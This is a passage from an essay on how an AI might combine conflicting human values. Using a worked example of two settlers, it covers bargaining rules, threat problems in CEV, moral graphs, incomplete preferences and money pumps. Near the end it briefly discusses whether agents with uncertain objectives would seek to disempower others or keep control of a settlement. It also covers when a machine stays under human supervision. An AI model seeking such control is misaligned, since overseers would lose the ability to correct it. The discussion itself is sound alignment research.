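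| If Miriam and Daniel fail to agree | Worth to Miriam and Daniel | Agreement when lotteries are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI builds nothing | 0 and 0 | B with probability 0.625, otherwise A |
| Each gets the worst of A, B and C | 2 and 0 | A fair coin between A and B |
| A fair coin picks who decides | 6 and 5 | The same fair coin |
| The growing city next door takes the site | 2 and 10 | B |
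| The religious landowners take the site | 10 and 0 | A |

No agreement improves on the coin flip, which is worth 6 to Miriam and 5 to Daniel. The mixed town (C) would give Daniel 6 but Miriam only 5, and any lottery that helps one of them hurts the other. If the mixed town were worth 7 to each of them, both would choose it over the flip.

The last two rows show how a default can determine the outcome before anyone negotiates. If the city will take the site anyway, Daniel has nothing to gain from talks, so he can refuse every offer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that a party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. An AI that treated the likely course of events as the disagreement point would preserve the advantages of whoever already owned the land.

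Starting from everyone's worst outcome has the same weakness as setting that outcome at 0 on everyone's scale. Suppose the AI again considers a settlement that bans religion, worth −10 to Miriam and 1 to Daniel. Although nobody proposes to build it, Miriam's starting point falls from 2 to −10. The products are now 0 for A, 12 × 10 = 120 for B, and 15 × 6 = 90 for C, and no lottery does better than B. Miriam loses her 50% chance of A because the AI considered a town that both she and Daniel would reject in favour of C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a variant that would prevent this by taking the worst outcomes only from options that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off.

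The example also shows how Nash's rule avoids Arrow's theorem. The rule violates Arrow's fourth condition because it ranks C above B from one starting point and B above C from another, although neither Miriam nor Daniel has changed their mind about B or C. The AI doesn't need a common scale for comparing people, but someone has to choose the third outcome from which it measures their gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that for moral uncertainty, bargaining was worse than at least one version of adding up the theories' scores, though they did not think the matter clear-cut.

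### When the starting point rewards threats

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) showed that using a random dictator as the starting point gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. This starting point seems fair because everyone has the same chance to decide. Parliamentary CEV also uses it, and its delegates act as if their votes were tickets in a lottery.

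He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the others offer them something they prefer to a small chance of it. The heretics' delegates treat this chance as real, so they agree to a lesser punishment that is certain. The lesser punishment can itself be horrific if the AI can devise something far worse.

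Yudkowsky restated the objection with numbers in a note that he added to the Arbital article in 2023. Suppose that 99% of people would create a world worth +1 to each of them, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. To a member of the majority, the random dictator point is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is worse than 0, the value of getting nothing. So if the 1% promised to do no harm, the majority would rather let them use every resource in the universe for their own purposes than risk the lottery.

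The calculation shows how much the majority would concede if it had to, but a bargaining rule might demand less. Suppose that the 1% value hell at 1, the majority's world at 0, and controlling everything without hurting anyone at 0.5. Nash's rule then gives the 1% about 3% of the resources if it weights the two groups by their numbers, and slightly more than half if it counts them as equal parties. But a rule that starts from the lottery can't leave the 1% worse off than the lottery would, so if they only want to hurt people, as Cederborg's fanatics do, every possible agreement includes hurting people.

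Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Cederborg (2025) argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the flaw went unnoticed because of the move from moral theories to people. Someone torn between two moral theories will rarely find that one demands the torture of the other, but among billions of people, some are certain to want others to suffer. The mechanism doesn't depend on scale, and one reader of the earlier post noted that a single sadist in a group of five could cause a milder version of the problem.

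Cederborg argues that the obvious repairs fail too. Without the lottery, a 51% majority who agree on everything have no reason to compromise. If they would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% hurt, an AI that always follows the majority will hurt the minority. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war deters a majority with such a mild preference from persecuting half the country, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk. Cederborg also argues that an AI limited to actions that make nobody worse off would have no permissible options, because among billions of people, any action, including doing nothing, will make somebody worse off.

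Adding up people's utilities after rescaling them to have the same variance creates a different kind of dictator. Suppose Bob gives a utility of 1 to one of *n* options and 0 to the rest. His standard deviation is about 1/√*n*, so rescaling to a variance of 1 stretches the gap between his favourite and everything else to about √*n*. An ordinary person who finds half of the options good and half bad has a gap of 2. With 10²⁴ options, Bob outweighs about 500 billion ordinary people. An AI choosing how to rearrange the world, or what successor to build, could easily have that many options.

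Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore a preference about another person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI counting it. This excludes the fanatics' preferences, because their victims would not approve. It is less clear whether the rule excludes Miriam's wish that Daniel live devoutly, which she regards as concern for his well-being and he regards as interference. If the AI sides with Daniel, it must already have a view about what is good for him. The rule also does not settle the choice of town, because Miriam's preference for A is partly about her own life and cannot be satisfied without affecting Daniel's.

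### Checking a callous majority

Even with protections against a destructive minority, a callous majority could still harm others. Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would be happy to create artificial people and enslave them. The artificial people would have no delegates, and the remaining 10% may not have enough influence to protect them, even in a parliament that lets this minority concentrate on the issue.

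Arbital suggests giving the people who contributed to the AI project a limited veto, in three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out what they would have it do. It then extrapolates the contributors, weighted by their contributions, who can only approve or reject the result.
2. If the contributors reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
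3. If the contributors reject this result as well, the AI shuts down safely or follows a fallback plan that people agreed on beforehand.

The AI also removes strategic thinking from the check, so that contributors don't reject a tolerable result in the hope of a better one at the next stage, and the people they check don't adjust their wishes to pass. Contributors judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. Arbital defends the second stage as a kind of poetic justice, because someone who would have overridden everyone else has little standing to complain when others override him.

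The veto limits what contributors can do, since they can't propose a world of their own. But they won't necessarily be kinder than the majority. If most of them would also like to own artificial people, the first result passes. Weighting them by contribution also requires someone to compare a programmer's work with an investor's money, and weighting money heavily would give a rich investor much of the veto.

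The filter in the second stage may also miss the people Daniel has most reason to fear. It removes people who are indifferent to others, but the zealot who wants theatre-goers driven out may care deeply about their souls. He would consult their extrapolated wishes, confident that they would thank him, and so he would pass the filter, while someone who would selfishly use absolute power to avoid all his neighbours might not.

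A commenter on the article objected to giving everyone on Earth equal weight. A rich person might want weight to follow present influence, a parent of many children might want to count future generations, and none of these proposals is so obvious that everyone would settle on it. The commenter argued that if the aim is to prevent conflict over AI, rather than to be just, each person needs enough influence to have no reason to defect, and that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. A project that loses its backers will never run either stage of the check.

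### Asking which value is wiser

Voting and bargaining use people's current values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried a method that uses people's judgements about how values improve. They argue that averaging values, or choosing the most popular, would discard what people learn as they face new situations. They also think bargaining requires too much information about acceptable trade-offs to work for large populations.

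Researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions for a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4, a language model, then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If a participant offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the model asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card", and 97% of participants completed one.

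GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another in a particular context. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count the person as wiser if the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. If a majority judged that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. For example, participants thought it wiser to help people express their own understanding than to hand them a list of viewpoints.

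The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value gains more from an arrow if it replaces a highly ranked value. This gave less common experience more weight than a simple vote would. Among participants who had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers included more participants, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

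About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought their value ended up in a fair position. About 75% said they gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran comparable groups on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's statements, and the moral graph scored higher on every relevant survey question. This is good evidence that people will accept such a process, but people can also like one that gives poor advice.

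The graph contained only one small circle, which seems encouraging after the example of Noor, Tomas and Eva. But its 100 arrows connect fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values, so there were few chances for circles to form. GPT-4 also wrote every story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A stricter test would show half the participants the same change in reverse and see whether they endorsed that too.

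This matters a great deal for A and B. A language model could write a moving story about a painter who finds in prayer what she had looked for in art, and an equally moving one about a believer who finds the reverse. Participants could endorse both without having lived either life. The study did not test disagreements this deep across cultures, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they do not yet know how well the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, although they were training one on a larger graph.

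If majorities endorsed both stories, the arrows between A and B would form a circle. Klingefjord and colleagues cannot resolve such circles within the graph, so they suggest building separate, personalised models or using another method such as voting. If neither story won a majority, there would be no arrow. The researchers made no recommendation between the two values in about 4% of cases, which they accept as a form of pluralism that leaves the model some discretion. An AI planning the settlement would have to use that discretion to build one town, since the graph would not show which value was wiser.

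## Ranking and choosing when some comparisons are missing

An AI can still use a moral graph that has no arrow between some pairs of values, as long as it relies only on the existing arrows. It could plan the settlement the same way, by ranking the towns it can compare and leaving the other pairs unranked. It would then need a rule for choosing between unranked towns, because it has to build one of them.

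### One utility function for each informed version

The two versions of Miriam have opposite preferences between the religious community (A) and the city of the arts (B), so no single utility function can represent both. Economists deal with this by using a set of functions. One option ranks at least as high as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. For two lotteries *p* and *q* and a set of functions *U*,

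*p* ≽ *q* if and only if every *u* in *U* has at least as high an expected value under *p* as under *q*.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, explain that preferences take this form if they satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory except completeness, with a slightly stronger continuity axiom. They drop completeness because a person may be unable to rank some options, or may have a complete ranking that an observer has only partly identified. The mathematics is the same in both cases, which is convenient for an AI that can't tell them apart.

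Suppose that Daniel also has two informed versions, one formed by the city and one who came to love the religious community. The four versions value the towns as follows, with the mixed town (C) always one unit better than the same town with worse water (D):

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam, formed by A | 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Miriam, formed by B | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Daniel, formed by B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
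| Daniel, formed by A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

All four versions prefer C to D, but they disagree about every other pair. If the AI ranks one town above another only when all four agree, it can rule out only D. This ranking doesn't depend on how the AI compares Miriam with Daniel, since each version compares the towns only by her or his own numbers. To rank more pairs, the AI has to weigh one person's gains against another's losses.

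### How exact a comparison between people has to be

Sen (1970) wrote in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that earlier writers had assumed people's welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all. He developed a continuum of assumptions between these extremes, which he called partial comparability. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) illustrated it with the burning of Rome. Most people would accept that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even though nobody can match his utility with theirs unit for unit. Suppose Nero gained 100 units and 500,000 other Romans lost 10 each. The fire could then have been for the best only if one of Nero's units was worth more than 50,000 of theirs.

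Partial comparability replaces a single exchange rate with a range, and ranks one outcome above another only if its total is higher at every rate in the range. Take just the Miriam formed by A and the Daniel formed by B, and let *k* be the number of Miriam's units that one of Daniel's is worth. The totals are 10 for A, 2 + 10*k* for B and 5 + 6*k* for C. If the AI knows only that *k* is between ½ and 2, it can't rank any pair, because the order is A, C, B at one end of the range and B, C, A at the other. If it knows that *k* is between 0.9 and 3, it can rank all three. This range is wider than the first, but the order is B, C, A whenever *k* is above about 0.83.

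Sen thought that rather limited comparisons would often be enough for a decision. He also reported that comparisons of level alone, such as judging one person worse off than another, are enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Deciding what to compare is harder. Someone living in lasting poverty may adjust her desires to what she can get, so Sen distrusted measures of pleasure or satisfied desire. He preferred to compare people's capabilities, meaning their real freedom to live in ways they have reason to value.

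That would protect Miriam from a town that taught her to want little. It might also favour B from the start, because residents of an open city can choose among more ways of life than members of an enclosed community. The Miriam shaped by A would object that having many ways to live is not what makes a life good. An AI could allow for her objection by including her standard in its range, but it would then leave more pairs unranked.

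### Harsanyi's theorem with and without complete preferences

Suppose the AI wants to combine people's utilities but doesn't want to assume at the outset that adding them is right. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that adding follows from three premises:

- Each person has complete preferences over lotteries that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- So does the group, or an AI acting for it.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too.

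The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones,

*W*(*x*) = *θ*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *θ*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *θ*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *γ*,

where *γ* is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. If the group also ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, the weights can all be zero or positive.

Under the third premise, the group's value for a lottery depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. If the AI tosses a coin to choose between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities from the two. By the second premise, the group's value is also halfway between its values for the two lotteries. The same reasoning applies to mixtures with other odds, so the group's value must be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, plus a constant.

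Critics usually attack the second premise. Suppose the settlement has one house with a garden, and the group thinks it equally good for Miriam or Daniel to get it. The premise implies that a coin toss can't be better than simply giving the house to Miriam. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer. Nash's bargaining rule also violates the premise, because it can rank a lottery between towns A and B above both of them.

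The theorem does not determine the weights, so somebody still has to decide how Miriam's units compare with Daniel's. It also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Danan and colleagues cite a series of results showing that if people disagree about them, no method of aggregation satisfies all the corresponding premises. Extrapolation would remove disagreements about the water supply, but it may not remove one about whether God will reward those who live in A.

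Danan and colleagues studied the theorem when individuals and the group may have gaps in their preferences. They kept the condition that if everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the group. They found that, subject to a technical condition, every function in the group's set must still be a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set. The group's preferences therefore keep their utilitarian form, but with a set of weighted sums instead of a single one. If the group has to follow only unanimous indifference, a sum may need two functions for each person, one of them with a negative weight.

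The result doesn't determine how large that set is. The AI could use only the sum of the first Miriam and the Daniel formed by B, which ranks B above C and C above A, or only the sum of the first Miriam and the Daniel formed by A, which gives the opposite order. Both complete rankings are consistent with everything that all four versions agree on. Danan and colleagues note that a group's preferences can be more complete than those of its members, or less complete if the group is unsure of the weights. A designer can therefore remove the gaps by ignoring some of the versions, and the theorem doesn't rule out an AI that picks the version of Daniel it finds convenient. Danan and colleagues mention a further condition, related to Arrow's condition about irrelevant alternatives, that would require the group to use every function in everyone's set.

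### Four totals

If the AI leaves out no version and gives Miriam and Daniel equal weight, there are four ways to pair their versions:

| Versions added | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam formed by A, Daniel formed by B | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Miriam formed by A, Daniel formed by A | 18 | 6 | 11 |
| Miriam formed by B, Daniel formed by B | 3 | 19 | 11 |
| Miriam formed by B, Daniel formed by A | 11 | 13 | 11 |

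D gets 9 every time, so C is still better than D. No pair among A, B and C has the same order in all four rows, so those comparisons are missing. Equal weights already assume a common scale for Miriam and Daniel, so the missing comparisons come from disagreement between versions of the same person, and they would remain even if the AI knew how to compare people. If the AI were also unsure of the exchange rate, that could remove comparisons but not add any.

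It still has to choose, and reasonable rules give different answers. One rule permits any option that no other option beats in every row, which here means A, B or C. This is Sen's "intersection maximization", which Doody lists in *Hard Choices Made Harder* among theories that work with sets of functions. It is the natural rule for someone who gives weight only to what the rankings share.

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stricter rule, which requires an option to be best on at least one admissible function. A is best in the second row and B in the other three, so C is never best. C isn't best on any probability mix of the rows either. The scores of A and B add up to at least 22 in every row, so in any mix at least one of them beats C's 11 unless both equal exactly 11. That tie would require a mix of only the rows where A and B add up to exactly 22, but A is below 11 in both of those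 rows. Levi's rule therefore excludes the mixed town, though neither Miriam nor Daniel has a version that ranks it last.

Cautious rules do the reverse. Maximin chooses the option whose worst total is highest. The worst totals are 3 for A, 6 for B and 11 for C, so it selects C. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one in the same row and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 16 for A, 12 for B and 8 for C, so it also selects C. If the AI instead averages the four rows, B wins with 12.5, ahead of C with 11 and A with 10.5.

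| Rule | Towns it permits |
|---|---|
| Nothing else is better in every row | A, B or C |
| Best in some row or mix of rows | A or B |
| Highest average | B |
| Maximin | C |
| Minimax regret | C |

Miriam's and Daniel's preferences are the same on every line of this table. Because a comparison is missing, the result depends on the choice of rule, and someone has to defend that choice on other grounds. A designer might favour caution because the town will stand for generations. But maximin depends only on the worst case, so a single eccentric version of Daniel who loathed mixed towns could overturn the result.

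The cautious rules are also sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. Adding 6 to every number for the Miriam formed by A doesn't change her preferences, even between gambles, but it changes the worst totals to 3 for A, 12 for B and 11 for C, so maximin selects B. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares options only within a row, but adding an option it rejects can change which of the others it selects. Suppose someone proposes an artists' colony with no place of worship, which the two versions formed by B value at 12 each, the Miriam formed by A at 0 and the Daniel formed by A at 1. The colony's largest shortfall is 17, so the rule rejects it. But the colony would total 24 in the third row, which raises C's largest shortfall to 13 and leaves B's at 12, so the AI builds B instead of C.

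C is undominated only if the AI may not use lotteries. If the AI builds A with a 45% chance and B with a 55% chance, the expected totals in the four rows are 11.1, 11.4, 11.8 and 12.1, all higher than C's 11. But both versions of Daniel prefer C to this lottery (6 against 5.5 for one and 5.8 for the other). The lottery has a higher total in every row because Miriam gains more than Daniel loses. If we multiplied Daniel's numbers by 1.5, the lottery would have a lower total than C in the first row. So dismissing the mixed town because of the lottery relies on the common scale.

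### A series of swaps that ends in a loss

Gaps in a ranking may be dangerous for an AI that makes more than one choice. Let A* again be the religious community with slightly better water, and suppose the AI has approved a plan for it. A builder suggests B instead. The AI can't rank the two, so it may agree. Later the builder suggests A in place of B, and the AI may agree again. It would then have exchanged A* for A, which every version of Miriam and Daniel thinks is worse. If it would also pay a small fee to go back from A to A*, the builder could repeat the series and collect the fee each time. Philosophers call this a money pump.

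An AI with one complete ranking would never make this series of swaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls Johan Gustafsson's 2022 version of the argument the most extensive. Gustafsson used a money pump to argue that rational preferences must be complete, then relied on completeness to defend the other axioms of expected utility theory. If his argument for completeness fails, his arguments for the other axioms need other support.

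The first step is weaker than the corresponding argument against circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make each swap, whereas the AI with gaps in its preferences is only permitted to make the swaps and could refuse. Gustafsson accepts this difference. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, say that money-pump arguments against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

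The usual reply is to let earlier choices limit later ones. A comment under the LessWrong post *why not subagents* defends a version called the Caprice Rule, which lets an agent choose freely between options it can't rank but forbids it from choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If the AI has given up A* for B, it can keep B or return to A*, but it can't accept A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a similar rule, from a 2023 paper by Petersen, that protects agents with incomplete preferences against money pumps.

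Memory alone isn't enough, because an agent can also lose by refusing an exchange. Suppose the AI has approved A, and the builder offers to exchange it for B, and then B for A*. If the AI considers only the first offer, it may keep A, although it could have had A*. The agent therefore has to look ahead, as the comment acknowledges. An AI that foresees the second offer will make at least the first exchange, after which either B or A* is acceptable.

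Critics could object that this rule makes the AI's choice depend on its history. Two AIs might each hold a plan for B and receive an offer of A, but only the one that had never given up A* could accept, even though the town would be equally good in both cases. This seems tolerable, since people often treat a decision as closed after giving something up for it. Bradley reaches a related conclusion in *Pick the sugar*, using a puzzle about choosing between a diving holiday and a safari. He argues that someone can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, and that the link between what a person prefers and what she may rationally choose is subtler than philosophers usually assume.

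Another complaint is that the AI has effectively filled the gap, because after giving up A* for B it behaves as if B were better than A. But it didn't have to prefer B beforehand, and it can still treat B and A* as unranked. The comment also replies to the idea that an agent with gaps would do better by committing in advance, with some probability, to trades that complete its preferences. The Caprice Rule already gives the agent whatever it would gain from those trades, so it has no reason to complete its preferences.

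In the settlement, the practical weakness is the need to keep records. If a town council takes over from the AI halfway through, it can avoid the loss only if it knows which plans the AI rejected. The AI could avoid needing such records by picking one of the four rows at the start and following it throughout. Its choices would then be consistent, but if it picked the third row, it would always ignore the versions of Miriam and Daniel who love A.

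### Opaque sweetening

An AI also has to choose between plans whose results it can't foresee. In *Take the sugar*, Caspar Hare (2010) set out a puzzle, now known as opaque sweetening, about such choices for people with gaps in their preferences. In Doody's version, Miriam has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and an extra $20 on either wouldn't give her one. A fair coin toss has decided which of two boxes holds the voucher for each holiday, and she can't see inside them. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box.

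| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

It seems that she must take the larger box, because each box gives her an even chance of each holiday and only the larger one includes $20. But if the coin landed heads, the larger box contains skiing and $20, which she doesn't prefer to the beach. If it landed tails, the larger box contains the beach and $20, which she doesn't prefer to skiing. So she knows in advance that she doesn't prefer what is in the larger box to what is in the other one.

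Doody shows that four plausible principles conflict here:

- If two options give the same prizes with the same probabilities, she should be indifferent between them.
- If one option gives her a better prize however the coin lands, she should prefer it.
- If she prefers one option to another and is indifferent between that other and a third, she should prefer the first to the third.
- If one option is never worse than another, however the coin lands, she doesn't have to prefer the other.

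The first principle implies that she should be indifferent between the regular box and the larger box without the money. The second implies that she should prefer the larger box with the money to the larger box without it. The third then implies that she should prefer the larger box with the money to the regular box, which contradicts the fourth. Doody observes that most people in the debate give up either the first principle or the fourth, and that the best reason for accepting one of these is also a reason to reject the other.

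An AI that uses sets of functions and compares expected values will take the larger box. Whatever numbers a function gives the two holidays, the average of the sweetened pair is higher than the average of the plain pair, so every function gives the larger box a higher expected value. This is a sensible result for the settlement. Suppose the AI knows that one of two possible sites will attract mostly devout settlers and the other mostly artists, but has no idea which. If the first site has better water, it would be odd if the AI were free to ignore the water because it can't rank A and B.

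Opponents argue that Miriam shouldn't prefer the larger box now, because she wouldn't prefer it if she knew what was in each box. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a simpler case. One gamble adds a bonus to a prize if a coin lands heads, and another adds the same bonus to the same prize if it lands tails. Miriam knows that her informed self will prefer one gamble to the other, yet she should be indifferent between them now. So people can't defer to every attitude that they know an informed self would have, and someone who wants Miriam to defer to a lack of preference has to explain why that attitude is special. Similarly, an AI that extrapolates a person's values may know what all of the person's informed versions would think about the final results and still have to reach its own view about the gamble.

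Francis and Gustafsson also argue that a person should care about the features that make outcomes good, not only about which outcome is better overall. Faith and art balance out between the two sites, since both sites have the same chance of each kind of town, but the water favours only the first site. An earlier paper, *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), likewise recommended comparing lotteries by the chances they give of good outcomes, even when some of those outcomes aren't comparable.

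Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, turned a related case into an argument that there are no such gaps in value. Suppose that a devout life and an artistic life are incomparable for each of two young settlers, Ilan and Rosa, and that better water doesn't change this. A coin will decide their lives in one of two ways:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, Ilan | Devout | Artistic |
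| Lottery 1, Rosa | Artistic | Devout |
| Lottery 2, Ilan | Devout, better water | Artistic |
| Lottery 2, Rosa | Devout, better water | Artistic |

Both settlers have better prospects under Lottery 2, because they have the same chances of each kind of life as under Lottery 1 and the devout life comes with better water. So Lottery 2 seems better overall, but each of its possible outcomes is incomparable with each possible outcome of Lottery 1. This conflicts with a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Negative Dominance, under which one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The conflict couldn't arise if all lives were comparable.

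Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that the most natural response for a believer in incomparability is to give up Negative Dominance. An AI using the four totals has already given it up, because the lottery between A and B beats C in every row even though neither A nor B does. Francis and Gustafsson give an everyday example, in which a job offers a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the first package against either of the others and still prefer it to the gamble, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days.

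This example seems decisive against Negative Dominance for anyone who accepts that some comparisons are missing, but it doesn't mean an AI must toss a coin between A and B. The job-seeker's risk and average payoff are both her own. But in the settlement, the lottery is better than C only because Miriam's expected gain outweighs Daniel's expected loss.

### Uncertain objectives in AI

Some researchers have argued that AI systems should have objectives that deliberately leave some outcomes unranked. Eckersley (2019) reached this conclusion in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* from paradoxes about the value of whole populations. One paradox starts with a small, very happy population. Making everyone in it happier and adding many people whose lives are worth living but much worse doesn't seem to make things worse. Equalising welfare at a level slightly above that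 of the added people also seems no worse. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living and which should be at least as good as the original. Most people reject that result, but no complete ranking can avoid it while satisfying the principles behind each step.

Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to adopt one of the unwelcome conclusions while people disagree so much about which one to accept. Learning an objective from human feedback wouldn't help if the result were still a complete ranking. He proposed leaving the objective uncertain instead, either by using a partial ranking or by assigning probabilities to different complete rankings.

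He proved that both methods need a minimum amount of uncertainty. For example, the majority votes of Noor, Tomas and Eva form a circle, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose the AI wants to respect all three majorities. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it has to rank A above C, which violates the third majority. So it has to leave at least two comparisons open, and the same is true for a circle of any length.

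If the AI chooses a complete ranking at random and *n* principles form a circle, it must have a probability of at least 1/*n* of violating at least one of them. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and can't all be below 1/*n*. If the AI chooses the rankings of Noor, Tomas and Eva with a probability of one third each, it violates each majority with a probability of one third, and no other probabilities could bring all three below that.

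An AI with such an objective must still act when the objective doesn't settle which option is better. Eckersley suggested that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good or do research to break the tie, but admitted that none of these is ideal. If the AI has probabilities, it could take the option most likely to be best when that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. If the four rows for the settlement are equally likely, B has a 75% chance of being best, A has 25% and C has none. B leads by 50 percentage points, so the AI would build B if the required margin were 40 points and ask someone if it were 60. It would never build C. The 75% reflects how many versions of each kind the AI simulated.

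Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents whose open-ended objectives are certain would almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives would not, unless those others threatened a wide range of objectives. He proved neither claim. One reason to doubt the second is that control over land, money and other people's decisions is useful for almost any purpose. If every function in an AI's set assigns a higher value to keeping control of the settlement than to giving it up, the AI can rank keeping control higher, even if there are many other options it cannot compare.

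*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a different reason for allowing gaps, based on how an AI learns what people want. The paper studies a game in which a machine can act, do nothing or defer to a human whose utility function it is trying to learn. It proves that the machine will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational human, but will stay under the supervision of a human who makes mistakes only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants.

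Developers commonly train language models by having people choose the better of two answers, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues show that this makes a person whose ranking has gaps look irrational. If Miriam has to choose between A and B every week, she may pick A one week and B the next, and a machine that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat one of her answers as an error. The more unreliable she seems, the less reason it has to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should stop assuming that people's rankings are complete. Eckersley had already complained that systems which let people express doubt took it to mean either that the person didn't know the answer or that the options were nearly equal. Neither interpretation fits Miriam, who may know both towns well and think a great deal depends on the choice.

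## Separate ways of life under shared rules

So far the AI has had to pick one town for both Miriam and Daniel to live in. Suppose instead that a river crosses the site, and the AI can build a smaller version of the religious community (A) on one bank and a smaller version of the city of the arts (B) on the other. In the bargaining example, the mixed town (C) was worth 5 to Miriam and 6 to Daniel, and a fair coin between A and B was worth 6 to her and 5 to him. If each of them values their own smaller town at 8, both prefer the divided site to the mixed town and to the coin. The AI can then reject C and the coin by the Pareto rule, without anyone having to appreciate both lives or weigh Miriam's gains against Daniel's.

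Someone still has to write the rules that the two banks share, such as those about water, trade, moving across the river and raising children. Proposals for separate ways of life differ on who should write such rules and what would justify them.

### Who writes the shared rules

Yudkowsky thought that if people chose to go on living under CEV, it should set a small number of universal background rules and leave the details of their lives alone. These rules would work like facts of nature rather than laws. One current rule, which he would gladly have replaced, is that people age, weaken and die. People should be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time and predict how they work. Humanity's extrapolated volition would choose the rules, so their authority would come from people wanting them on reflection. Yudkowsky kept this idea out of the starting procedure because it was only his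 guess about what people would want. If extrapolated people disagree about the background rules, the AI still has to combine conflicting values to choose them.

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) takes separation much further. He thinks that nobody can merge people's incompatible preferences without sacrificing someone's interests, and suggests not trying. Each person would instead get a simulated universe, which an AI would keep adjusting to that person's extrapolated values. The person could be a king, a slave or a villain there, and the other inhabitants could be characters with no experiences of their own. Two people could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values. A shared universe would suit each of them less than a private one, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option.

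The proposal assumes that AI can learn each person's values accurately. It also needs enough computing resources, for which Yampolskiy relies on Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of efficiently simulated universes. A superintelligence would run the physical world like an operating system and allocate resources to the universes, so it or its designers would decide the shared rules. Yampolskiy argues that the arrangement is better for everyone except agents who want other people to have universes that suit those people less well. He admits that allocating resources and protecting the physical world from people with extreme preferences still need work.

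Consent is another problem. Yampolskiy thinks users should probably forget that they live in a simulation, because knowing it might make them feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. Miriam could agree to this in advance, but she couldn't later decide to leave, since she wouldn't know she was in a simulation. The AI could wake her every ten years and ask whether she wanted to continue. But on waking she would learn that the congregation she had prayed with was simulated, and her answer might reflect that shock more than how good the life had been.

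*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping everyone in one world and letting communities shape the AI systems they use, within broader social limits. The systems would need information about their setting and would keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each have some authority over them. A company that supplied a general model would maintain basic safety limits while others adapted the model to local norms.

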